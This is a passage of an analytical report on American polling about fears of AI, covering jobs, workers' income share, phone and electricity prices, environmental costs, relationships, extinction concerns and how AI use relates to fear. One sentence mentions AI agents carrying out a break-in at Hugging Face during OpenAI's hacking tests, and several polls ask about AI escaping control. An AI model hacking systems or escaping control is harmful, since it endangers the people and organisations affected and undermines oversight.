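Quinnipiac found that 70% expect AI to reduce jobs, up from 56% a year earlier, but its question doesn't measure how large a loss they expect. Someone who expects AI to eliminate a few thousand jobs gives the same answer as someone who expects it to eliminate fifty million. Pew's question has the same limitation, and because it covers the next 20 years, its figure can include people who expect no trouble soon.

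Many people apparently judge AI's effect on jobs separately from its effect on the economy. In the Fox News poll, 56% said AI hurts job creation and 42% said it hurts the economy, so at least 14% of voters said it hurts job creation but didn't say it hurts the economy. In Annenberg's survey, 26% expected AI to do equal amounts of good and harm to the economy, and 17% weren't sure.

More of Chapman's respondents feared for the economy than for workers. This is probably because a nurse, for example, may expect AI to replace many office workers without being afraid of that prospect, while a damaged economy could affect the nurse too.

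CNN's result doesn't fit the idea that people are always more pessimistic about the country than about their own lives. In CNN's poll, a larger share expected AI to harm their own finances than expected it to harm the economy in either spring poll. Among people who took a side, 73% were negative in CNN's poll, compared with 67% in Annenberg's and 61% in Fox's. But CNN asked about five months later, after a summer of alarming AI news, and no poll in the table asked the same people both questions. Fox came close, although it asked about "daily lives", which involve more than money, and "hurts" led "helps" by only 5 points on that question.

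### How AI could do economic damage

AI could hurt the economy whether it works well or badly. If it can do people's jobs cheaply, some workers may lose work or bargaining power. If it disappoints, its investors could lose a fortune, and other people could spend less as a result. Meanwhile, building data centers uses up chips and electricity that other people want. A respondent who thinks AI will soon outperform everyone and a respondent who thinks it is a bubble can therefore give the same answer.

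#### Hiring

The US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group (Axios, "1m+ missing jobs," November 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The two organizations attribute the shortfall to a lack of hiring rather than layoffs, and they point to AI as a possible cause.

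Employment actually fell by 700,000. The 1.5 million figure is the gap between actual employment and an estimate of what it would have been if the pre-pandemic trend had continued, so it is only as reliable as that assumption. The trend comes from a long expansion with low interest rates. The Federal Reserve then raised rates from near zero in early 2022 to above 5% in 2023, just as technology companies were coming to regret how many people they had hired during the pandemic.

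The timing also suggests that something other than AI started the decline. It began in April 2023, only five months after the release of ChatGPT, when few employers could have reorganized their offices around it. AI may well have prolonged the decline, though.

A better test is to compare jobs that AI can do with jobs that it can't. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, does this with payroll records. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed, even after adjusting for shocks that affected a whole company. Employment among older workers in the same occupations did not fall similarly. This is consistent with employers keeping their staff but no longer recruiting, and high interest rates alone wouldn't obviously produce it. The white-collar shortfall covers many more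 people than these young workers, so the finding doesn't show that AI caused all of it.

The unemployment rate gives little cause for alarm. In *The 1960s Automation Freak-Out*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Pethokoukis (2026) points out that fears of automation are again spiking while unemployment is low. He suggests that history may have a lesson for people who are worried now. The 1960s support his view, since unemployment fell from about 7% in 1961 to below 4% in 1966, during a national argument about machines taking people's work.

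But low unemployment is weak evidence that AI has had no effect on hiring. A graduate who can't find an office job and works in a café counts as employed, and one who gives up and returns to university usually doesn't count as unemployed.

Executives disagree about how AI is affecting jobs, and most of them have a commercial interest in the answer. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, described AI as an easy excuse for layoffs in the first half of 2026. Huang has a reason to deflect blame from AI, since it runs on his company's chips. He may still be right, because telling shareholders that a company is adopting AI sounds much better than admitting it hired too many people. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, predicted that "AI is going to create a labor shortage" by creating jobs in new areas, but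 nobody can check that yet.

#### Workers' share of income

AI could also shift income from workers to company owners, even if people keep their jobs. In the third quarter of 2026, employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country. The year is on track to be the first with a share below half since records began in 1929, according to the International Business Times in "Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy..." (December 2026).

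A smaller share isn't the same as smaller pay. If total income grew by 4% in a year while workers' share slipped from 50% to 49.6%, their combined pay would still rise by about 3.2%:

1.04 × 49.6 / 50 ≈ 1.032

Prices and the number of workers also change, so the typical worker might gain less than that or nothing at all.

The share was also falling long before companies had useful AI. Economists have blamed weaker unions, foreign competition and the growing dominance of a few large companies, among other things. AI may be adding to the decline now, particularly through the profits of companies that sell chips and computing power, but the record low alone can't show how much.

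#### Phones and electricity

AI's effect on prices is easier to trace. Data centers need enormous amounts of memory, and the market research company IDC says supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of the available manufacturing capacity. IDC forecasts that shipments of phones and PCs will each fall by about 14% in 2026, and that the average smartphone price will rise by about 29% (Android Authority, "New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027," December 2026).

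The 29% probably overstates how much more a given phone costs. When manufacturers stop making cheap models, the average price rises even if no other price changes. But losing those models still hurts the people who buy them. IDC expects about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down two thirds from 533 million in 2025.

PJM, which runs the electric grid for all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, uses auctions to pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. These payments cost $14.7 billion for the year beginning in June 2025, and PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of that to existing and expected data centers. PJM's area has about 67 million residents, so the data centers' share comes to roughly $140 per resident, some of it paid indirectly through businesses.

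Data centers don't raise electricity bills everywhere. Ryan Wiser and colleagues found in *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (2025) that in recent years, states with faster growth in electricity use tended to have smaller price increases. A grid costs about the same to maintain whether it is busy or not, so a large new customer can reduce what everyone else pays toward it. Data centers raise bills when demand grows faster than companies can build power plants and lines, as in PJM's region.

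#### A fall in share prices

Investors have bid up the shares of AI-related companies, and Americans who own those shares feel richer and spend more. The economist Jason Furman estimated in "The AI Boom's Two Engines" (November 2026) that data center construction has so far raised US gross domestic product (GDP) by about 0.3%, and that construction and the stock market boom together have raised it by about 0.6%. So about half of the gain depends on share prices staying high.

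The damage from a crash could be much larger than the gain so far. Gita Gopinath, formerly the second-highest official at the International Monetary Fund, calculated in *The Economist* in October 2025 that a fall on the scale of the dot-com crash would destroy about $20 trillion of American households' wealth and could cut GDP growth by two percentage points. She did not estimate how likely such a crash was.

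The dot-com crash led to only a mild recession, partly because the losses fell mostly on shareholders. A crash is more likely to become a financial crisis when companies have borrowed heavily, because their lenders can fail too. Technology companies paid for the early data centers largely out of profits, but by late 2025 several were borrowing tens of billions of dollars to build more. Respondents who feared both AI and a financial collapse may have had this kind of crisis in mind.

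#### Growth and other benefits

Furman's 0.3% is a gain, but a surprisingly small one for what is set to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in US history. It is small because most of the money is spent on imports. GDP measures production within a country, so when an American company buys $1 billion of servers from Taiwan, the purchase adds $1 billion to investment, the import subtracts $1 billion, and GDP doesn't change.

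AI could make people richer mainly by letting them produce more in each hour of work, rather than through the building of data centers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in "Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent..." (November 2026) that output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year before. That growth is respectable, but at the low end of the range over the past two years, when AI was less capable and fewer people used it. Furman calls the signs of a productivity gain from AI "debatable and not large".

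GDP also misses most of the value of a free chatbot to the person who uses it. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson tried to measure this in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025) by asking Americans how much money they would need to give up generative AI for a month. The average answer was $98. With about 82 million users, this comes to

82 million × $98 × 12 ≈ $96 billion a year

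which is close to 0.3% of GDP, about the same as Furman's figure for data centers. People aren't very good at pricing something they have never had to pay for, so the estimate is rough. But the benefit is probably large, and no official growth figure includes it.

Americans' hopes for AI are mostly not about the economy. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* describes a late 2025 survey for Anthropic in which YouGov asked 51,993 people to choose their three biggest hopes for AI. Curing diseases came first at 48%, followed by helping people with disabilities at 36%. Technological progress and making everyday life easier each got 23%. A person could hold any of these hopes and still fear that AI will hurt the economy.

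## AI fears outside the top ten

The other AI items in the 2026 survey ranked lower. According to Marketplace, fear of AI hurting the environment was probably 19th, since it came just behind fear of high medical bills, which ranked 18th. Fears of AI replacing people at work and harming personal relationships were both in the top 25, just behind climate change and Iran using nuclear weapons.

The coverage gives no percentages for these items. If the shares decline down the list as they did in 2024 and 2025, about 43% or 44% of respondents feared AI's effect on the environment, and between 40% and 43% feared its effect on relationships. These rough estimates are too close together to show which fear is more common. Both are probably at least seven points below the 51.9% for AI and politics, which suggests that respondents distinguished between the AI items.

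### Harm to the environment

Data centers need electricity to run their chips and often water to cool them. In *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2024), Arman Shehabi and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centers used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023, up from 1.9% in 2018. They expected the share to reach 6.7% to 12% by 2028. These figures cover all data center uses, including video streaming and email, but AI is behind much of the growth.

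How much this harms the climate depends on where the electricity comes from. A data center that keeps an old coal plant open adds far more carbon than one that runs on new wind or nuclear power. Some of the harm is local. In Memphis, Elon Musk's xAI ran gas turbines beside its data center for about a year before the county granted a permit for 15 of them in July 2025, and nearby residents complained about the air.

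Data centers directly consume a small share of the country's water, though their water use gets a lot of attention. Shehabi and colleagues estimate that US data centers directly consumed about 66 billion liters in 2023, or roughly 48 million gallons a day, which is 0.1% of what the country's public water systems supply. The power plants that served them consumed about 12 times as much, so a data center's electricity usually accounts for more water use than its cooling does.

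Data centers can still cause a serious water problem for a single town. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021.

An individual's use of a chatbot adds very little. Google estimated in 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini chatbot took 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and about five drops of water. Ten such prompts a day for a year would use

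10 × 365 × 0.24 ≈ 880 watt-hours

which is less than 0.01% of what an average American home uses in that time. The estimate leaves out the electricity for training the model, and an AI agent that works on a task for hours uses far more than one prompt does. But people who fear for the environment have more reason to worry about how companies power the whole industry than about their own questions to a chatbot.

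#### Local opposition

Residents were fighting data centers well before Chapman's interviews in April. Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, counted $64 billion of US projects that local opponents blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Of the elected officials who publicly opposed projects, 55% were Republicans and 45% were Democrats.

Opposition to data centers then hardened. Marketplace covered resistance in Monterey Park, California, in September, and in October it reported that data center construction had become an issue in Minnesota's midterm elections. By then, ABC News was reporting that most Americans opposed building more data centers. Fear of AI hurting the environment may therefore have been more common when Chapman published its results than when it conducted the survey.

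It may also have stayed about the same, because people oppose data centers for many reasons, including noise, the loss of farmland and expected increases in electricity bills. A resident who opposes a local data center might answer "not afraid" to the environment item, while someone who lives hundreds of miles from the nearest one might be very afraid of AI's effect on the climate.

### Harm to personal relationships

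"AI harming personal relationships" could refer to a husband who spends his evenings talking to a chatbot, a teenager who stops confiding in friends, or a scammer who imitates a relative's voice. The wording also doesn't specify whose relationships are at risk, so some respondents presumably thought of their own families and others of society in general.

Attachment to chatbots is probably a large part of it. Companies such as Replika sell AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner, but people also grow attached to general-purpose chatbots. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users said they had lost a friend. So many users protested that the company brought the model back for paying customers within days.

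Parents have particular reason to think about attachment to AI companions. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families about technology, surveyed 1,060 American teenagers in 2025 and found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. Chapman interviews only adults, so its results can reflect teenagers' attachment only through adults' fears about it.

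*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) describes a May poll by Elon University in which 69% said AI would weaken bonds between people (33% "a lot" and 36% "somewhat"). The report describes the respondents as US adults in the text but as users of AI language models in the footer. If only users took part, the share among all adults could be different. The 69% is far more than the 40% to 43% who seem to have reported fear in Chapman's survey a month earlier, though people can expect weaker bonds without fearing them.

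Research on the harm itself is mixed. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who used ChatGPT the most each day tended to end up lonelier and to socialize less. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different kinds of conversation but let them choose how long to talk, so heavy use may have been a sign of loneliness rather than its cause.

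These findings are compatible because a chat can make someone feel better in the moment and also remove a reason to call a friend. Rainie and Anderson report that users say chatbots have offered better advice than they might have gotten from family or friends. That is a benefit, but people stay close to their family and friends partly by asking them for advice.

### Hope and worry about particular technologies

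Chapman's researchers also asked people whether particular technologies made them feel hope or worry. Unlike the main list of fears, these questions let people express optimism. Marketplace gives the direction of five answers, though not the percentages:

| More hope than worry | More worry than hope |
|---|---|
| New ways to produce clean energy | Companies using technology to monitor employees |
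| Medical advances that help people live longer | Genetically engineering babies |
| | People having romantic relationships with AI |

Americans seem to judge each new technology largely by what it is for, and evidently don't fear new technology as such. A drug that adds ten years to people's lives would change society more than software that counts an office worker's keystrokes, but the drug gives Americans hope and the software doesn't. Nearly everyone would like to live longer, while monitoring benefits the employer and the employee has to put up with it.

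The same may be true of AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which reports on a September 2026 poll, describes Americans as optimistic about the scientific advances AI could bring but concerned about jobs. Researchers already use AI to look for new drugs, so a person could be hopeful about AI in medicine and fearful of it in politics.

But Chapman's five answers can't prove that a technology's purpose is what matters, because the survey paired each technology with only one purpose. The hopeful descriptions also mention benefits and omit drawbacks. "Clean" energy names a benefit but leaves out the cost and the possibility of a wind turbine near someone's house. "Monitoring employees" leaves out any benefit, such as an alarm that wakes a truck driver who is falling asleep. Respondents might have reacted to the descriptions more than to the technologies.

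A better test would keep the technology the same and change the purpose. Pew Research Center did this in *Public Views of Gene Editing for Babies Depend on How It Would Be Used* (2018). It found that 72% of Americans thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease the baby would have at birth, but only 19% thought so when the aim was to make the baby more intelligent. Chapman's respondents might have been hopeful rather than worried about genetic engineering if the question had mentioned disease.

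The answers also don't show how strongly people feel or what they would accept. "More hope than worry" could describe a split of 80 to 10 or of 45 to 40. Many people who are hopeful about clean energy in general still oppose a solar farm near their home, and people who use chatbots every day may likewise oppose a data center.

### Human extinction and loss of control

After Brancaccio described the fears about politics and the economy on Marketplace, his host, Kimberly Adams, joked about "AI destroying the world". He hadn't mentioned such a fear, and Chapman's researchers don't appear to have asked about it. The coverage of the 2026 results describes five AI items, and none concerns AI escaping human control or causing human extinction. Reporters would very likely have mentioned such an item if it had ranked high.

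Chapman came closest in 2015, when it asked about robots that can make their own decisions and act on them, a question Liang and Lee later analyzed.

The ranking can include only fears that the survey asked about, so the absence of extinction from the list isn't evidence that few people fear it. For the same reason, AI and politics may not be Americans' greatest fear about AI, even though it ranks high.

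The Independent's *Anxiety about implications of AI is rapidly in the US* (2026), an April summary of Stanford University's yearly report on AI, says the public worries mainly about jobs, the economy, elections and relationships, rather than superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Those subjects match four of Chapman's five AI items, so the researchers' choice of items seems sensible for that time.

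#### Polls that did ask

In September 2026, three pollsters asked about AI threatening or harming people. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports the results of the *Politico* poll of more than 2,000 adults.

| Source | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | How concerned they were that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all |
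| Landymore (*Politico* poll) | How likely it is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two thirds at least a "moderate" chance; 17% "almost certain"; 22% very small or no risk |
| CBS News | Whether they worry that AI models "will act on their own to harm people" | "Most" do |

(The quoted phrases in the middle column come from the pollsters' reports and may differ from the questions people answered.)

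These numbers are high, but the poll questions were worded fairly broadly. Quinnipiac University's 73% includes people who were only somewhat concerned about something that "could potentially" happen, and the threat need not succeed. *Politico*'s respondents could call a chance "moderate" whether they had 5% or 50% in mind. Some of the 17% who were almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity may not expect it to. CBS's question about an AI model acting on its own to harm people could cover harm as limited as emptying someone's bank account.

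Landymore's headline is also too strong, since the *Politico* figures are about the chance of a disaster and not about terror.

Respondents don't need to be unusually pessimistic to see a moderate chance, though. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control, and more than a third gave at least 10%.

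The timing probably raised the September figures, but it's hard to tell by how much. Landymore notes that the poll followed the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had then called on the leading US companies to cooperate to slow AI down. Most of the public didn't dismiss such warnings, since only 26% in the *Politico* poll thought AI leaders were making them as a marketing stunt.

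Many Americans were worried about AI long before the 2026 survey. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023, 61% said AI could threaten humanity's future. In June 2025, YouGov asked about a more extreme outcome, AI causing the end of the human race, and 43% were very or somewhat concerned. Because the questions are worded so differently, these polls can't be used to tell whether the fear has grown.

When Quinnipiac University repeated a question in September, 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, compared with 55% in March. The alarming news about the end of humanity apparently did little to change people's expectations of AI's effect on their own lives.

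#### Fear of AI and fear of people who use it

Quinnipiac University also asked people to choose between two concerns:

| More concerned about... | Share |
|---|---|
| Humans using AI to harm humanity | 52% |
| Autonomous AI agents harming humanity | 33% |
| Neither (volunteered) | 2% |
| No opinion | 12% |

Misuse by people was clearly the more common main concern, but those who chose it weren't necessarily relaxed about AI itself. Since 73% of adults were concerned about human survival and only 33% chose autonomous agents, at least 40% were concerned about survival but did not name agents as the greater danger.

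Some of the 73% may have thought that people would cause the catastrophe, for example by using AI to design a biological weapon. The question about survival covers that as well as an AI that escapes control, so the 73% figure doesn't measure only fear of losing control.

Misuse is also easier to picture, since most people have heard of scams and fake videos but few have seen an AI system pursue its own aims. The two dangers overlap. The July break-in at Hugging Face could count as either, because AI agents carried it out while people at OpenAI were testing how well the agents could hack.

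## Who is more afraid of AI

The coverage of the 2026 survey compares only two groups. Among people who never use AI, 55% feared that it would harm the political process, compared with 46% of people who use it at least once a week.

On Marketplace, David Brancaccio said he couldn't tell from the data whether familiarity leads to trust or "techies are by nature techno-optimists". According to カラパイア, Chapman's researchers can't tell either.

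### How solid the gap is

The coverage doesn't say how many respondents were in each group, but another poll allows a rough estimate. In December 2025, Navigator Research found that 77% of Americans used AI and 49% used it at least weekly. If Chapman's 1,221 respondents were similar, about 598 were weekly users and 281 never used AI. The margin of error for the difference between the two groups would be

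1.96 × √(deff × (0.46 × 0.54 / 598 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 281))

which gives 7.1 points with equal weights and 9.5 points with the design effect of about 1.8 that the 2026 margin of error implies. The nine-point gap falls between the two, so chance could just about explain it.

The same estimate produces a puzzle. Navigator's figures leave 28% of Americans who use AI less than once a week. For the overall share to reach 51.9%, the share x of these occasional users who were afraid must satisfy

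0.49 × 46 + 0.23 × 55 + 0.28 × x = 51.9

so x is about 60%, higher than among people who never use AI. If fear instead fell steadily with use, weekly users could make up only about a third of Chapman's sample. Either Chapman's respondents use AI much less than Navigator's, perhaps because the two surveys define it differently, or people who use AI now and then are the most afraid.

Other surveys make it likely that users and non-users really differ. Gallup asked Americans whether AI was just another technological advancement or a novel threat. The University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* describes a survey from spring 2025, and *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, from the US think tank Economic Innovation Group, reports an analysis of workers.

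| Source | View | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | AI is just another technological advancement | 71% (daily users) | 35% |
| University of Exeter | Generative AI threatens job security (UK) | 21% | 48% |
| EIG | AI is a threat to jobs (workers only) | 31 points lower than non-users | – |

These gaps are three or four times as large as Chapman's. One plausible reason is that the politics item is largely about what other people will do with AI. Someone who uses a chatbot every day learns a lot about its abilities and mistakes, but very little about whether a campaign will fake a video.

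### What could explain it

There are three main explanations, and each could be partly true. They make different predictions:

| Explanation | If researchers gave AI to people at random | If more people chose to use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI reduces fear | Those people would become less afraid | Fear would fall, other things being equal |
| Fear keeps people from using AI | Nothing would change | The calmer non-users would start first, and overall fear would stay the same |
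| Something else, such as a liking for technology, affects both | Nothing would change | Overall fear would stay the same |

EIG suggests that using AI may work as "a kind of exposure therapy", because users see its limitations for themselves.

Stephany and Duszynski (2026), in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, argue that worry also discourages use, particularly among women. They analyzed UK government surveys of 9,172 people from 2023 and 2024, in which 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI at least weekly for personal purposes. The gap was especially wide among people who worried about AI's effects on society, and it exceeded 45 percentage points among young, digitally fluent people with strong concerns. Stephany and Duszynski regard this caution as a reasonable response to real harms rather than a lack of confidence or skill. But the surveys sampled different people each year, so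 they can't show that the worry came before the decision not to use AI.

For a third factor to explain the gap, it has to be related to both use and fear. Sex is a candidate, since women use AI less and tend to be warier of it, but it probably explains little. Stephany and Duszynski cite a US survey in which 50% of men and 37% of women had used generative AI. By those figures, women make up about 43% of users and 56% of non-users. Even if women were 10 points more likely than men to fear AI's effect on politics, this would produce a gap of only

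(0.56 − 0.43) × 10 ≈ 1.3 percentage points

between users and non-users.

Personality may matter more. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an online study in which people who were less neurotic, less lonely and more familiar with technology tended to view AI's large-scale impact more favorably.

Chapman's researchers could check this with the answers they already have. If weekly users are also less afraid of sharks and earthquakes, they are probably calmer people in general. If they are less afraid only of the AI items, general calmness can't be the reason, but they might still be less afraid because they like technology.

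### Evidence from an experiment

The most direct way to test whether using AI reduces fear of it is to decide at random who uses it. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia did this in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age adults in the UK who had ChatGPT accounts (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024). They encouraged 504 participants to use ChatGPT for three short tasks and told the other 537 not to. The tasks were improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a difficult passage.

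Afterwards, people in the ChatGPT group were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial to themselves or in general. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much beforehand, so this is good evidence that using AI can improve people's opinion of it.

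The study is weaker evidence about lasting fear. Participants answered the questions just after ChatGPT had helped them with their work, in a single session that typically took 28 minutes, so the effect could have faded within days. Although 23% of participants said they never used ChatGPT, everyone had been curious enough to open an account, so the results may not apply to people who avoid AI because it frightens them.

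Using ChatGPT in the experiment also had no clear overall effect on whether people expected to lose their job to technology or to someone more skilled with it. Yet the ChatGPT group became more supportive of government retraining programs, and Haslberger and colleagues suggest that its members were thinking of workers less fortunate than themselves. People may grow more comfortable with AI and still worry about what it will do to others.

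### Users who fear for their jobs

Workers who use AI on the job are often more afraid of it than those who don't. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 25,100 US workers between December 2024 and March 2026 for *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*. Workers who used generative AI on the job put their chance of losing that job to it within two years at 25% on average, compared with 18% for those who didn't.

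Part of this difference could arise because some workers, such as programmers, use AI more and have jobs that it can more easily do. But even among workers in the same broad occupation and demographic group, estimates were 3.2 points higher for each extra ten hours of weekly use. The more fearful users were also more likely to use AI for programming and mathematics, and less likely to use it for help with writing (about a third did, compared with nearly half of the less fearful users). Hartley and colleagues infer that people become afraid when they watch AI do the central part of their job.

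Their result does not necessarily contradict the British figures, in which users felt less threatened, because the two surveys asked different questions. The British survey let people call AI an opportunity for their job security, and someone can see more opportunity than threat while still thinking they have a one in four chance of losing their job.

*Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* (Makridis) analyzed four waves of Gallup surveys of American workers from 2023 to early 2026, with some workers surveyed more than once. In most waves, people who used AI daily or several times a week were more than twice as likely as less frequent users to say their job was very likely to disappear within five years. The link was much weaker among workers who felt their employer cared about their wellbeing, even when comparing the same workers' answers over time.

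Following the same people over time rules out stable differences between them, such as lifelong optimism about technology, as explanations, but it can't rule out events that affect both AI use and fear. For example, if a company introduces AI while its managers are talking about layoffs, its employees will use AI more and fear for their jobs more, even if using AI has no effect on their fear.

Smaller studies that surveyed people more than once suggest that experience with AI changes their worries rather than simply removing them. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) compared the concerns of staff at a state transportation department before and after they tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Among those whose attitude to Copilot held steady or improved, the share concerned about accuracy fell from 76% to 46%, but the share who picked one of the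 other concerns rose from 20% to 43%. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), 114 people became more dependent on AI over more than a year, while their positive and negative attitudes toward it both weakened. Neither result has a comparison group that didn't use AI, so other events in those months could have caused the changes.

None of these studies covered AI's effect on elections or politics. Together they suggest that using AI makes it seem less strange, but that using it heavily for one's own work can make it seem more threatening.

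### Whether fear will fall as use spreads

Chapman economist Seth Benzell thinks fear of AI may decline over time because the number of users is growing quickly, according to カラパイア. This follows only if using AI reduces fear. If people use AI because they are already less afraid of it, getting others to try it won't reduce their fear.

Even if use explained the whole gap, the decline would be modest. Suppose that every American became a weekly user and was then exactly as afraid as today's weekly users. The share who fear AI's effect on politics would fall from 51.9% to 46%, which would put it just outside the 2026 top ten. A more realistic change, in which another 20% of adults went from never using AI to using it weekly, would lower the share by

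0.20 × 9 = 1.8 percentage points

which is too small for Chapman's survey to detect from one year to the next.

So far, wider use hasn't brought national concern down. Hartley and colleagues found that the share of US workers using generative AI at work reached about 30% in early 2025 and then the mid-to-high 30s, yet Pew's measure of concern has stayed near 50% since 2023 and YouGov found concern rising this September. These trends are compatible with users being less afraid, as an invented population of 100 people shows:

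| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 30 people, 12 afraid (40%) | 50 people, 22 afraid (44%) |
| Non-users | 70 people, 42 afraid (60%) | 50 people, 32 afraid (64%) |
| **Everyone** | **100 people, 54 afraid (54%)** | **100 people, 54 afraid (54%)** |

Between the two years, 20 non-users start using AI, 10 of whom are afraid of it. Nobody changes their mind, so the overall share who are afraid stays at 54%, even though that share is 20 points lower among users than non-users in both years. The share rises within both groups because the newcomers are more afraid than the existing users and less afraid than the remaining non-users.

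Benzell could also be right that using AI lowers fear but wrong about the trend. If wider use lowered fear by 1.8 points while alarming news raised it by 3, fear would rise by 1.2 points. Something like this may have happened in Switzerland, where *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compared surveys from before and after ChatGPT's release. The share of answers calling a use of AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.87% to 30.09%, even though far more people could try AI by then.

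Comparisons between countries don't support the forecast either. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future. This shows that widespread use and widespread fear can go together, but not that AI use causes fear, because rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways.

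### Party

The coverage of Chapman's 2026 results has no breakdown by party, age, sex or education, so the evidence on these groups comes from other surveys.

Democrats now seem to be the most alarmed by AI. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll for The Economist from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is far too large to be due to chance.

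But in Navigator Research's December 2025 survey, 73% of Republicans were concerned about the increased use of AI, slightly more than the 70% of all Americans. Only 58% of independents were concerned, so the figure for Democrats must have been in or near the 70s. The parties' views may have diverged over the following nine months, or Republicans who are concerned about a risk may be less inclined to call it "very serious".

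The partisan gap may partly reflect who holds power. In April 2026, 23% of Americans told Navigator Research that tech and AI companies had too much influence over Donald Trump specifically. Democrats have reason to dislike an industry they associate with a president they oppose. If this drives the gap, it should shrink or reverse when a Democrat next becomes president, as partisan gaps in views of the economy often do.

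The effect of party also depends on what the question is about. EIG found that being a Democrat or a Republican made little difference to whether workers saw AI as a threat to jobs. However, *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* reports a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians in which voters' beliefs about who gains and loses from AI already split along party lines. Chapman's politics item may well show a larger party gap than its workforce item, since the word "political" makes people think of their opponents.

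### Age, sex and education

Americans' views of AI in general differ little by age or sex. Gallup found that most demographic groups were closely split over whether AI was an ordinary advance or a novel threat.

Young adults are among the heaviest users of chatbots, but trust in businesses to use AI responsibly has fallen sharply among adults under 30. This complicates the idea that familiarity brings comfort, since young adults may know the technology well and still distrust the companies that sell it. Many of them are also looking for their first job at a time when employers are hiring fewer office workers.

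Women were more cautious than men on some questions in the UK experiment. Among participants who didn't use ChatGPT, women were less likely to expect to benefit from AI and more likely to want the government to limit it. Using ChatGPT made men about 10 points more likely to say that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, but women only about 1 point more likely. The sample was too small to establish that the effects really differed, but if they did, wider use of ChatGPT would reassure men more than women.

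The evidence on education and class is mixed. In the British part of the University of Exeter survey, 58% of working-class respondents said generative AI threatened their job security, compared with 32% of those who considered themselves middle or upper class. But Haslberger and colleagues found no difference in general attitudes to AI between graduates and non-graduates who did the study's tasks without it.

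In the United States, the jobs most exposed to AI are often office jobs that require a degree. Workers in more exposed occupations estimated a 21% chance of losing their job to AI, compared with 16% for other workers, according to Hartley and colleagues. Workers with graduate degrees were more than twice as likely to use AI at work as those without a college degree. An American lawyer may have more reason than a plumber to fear AI at work, and more experience using it.
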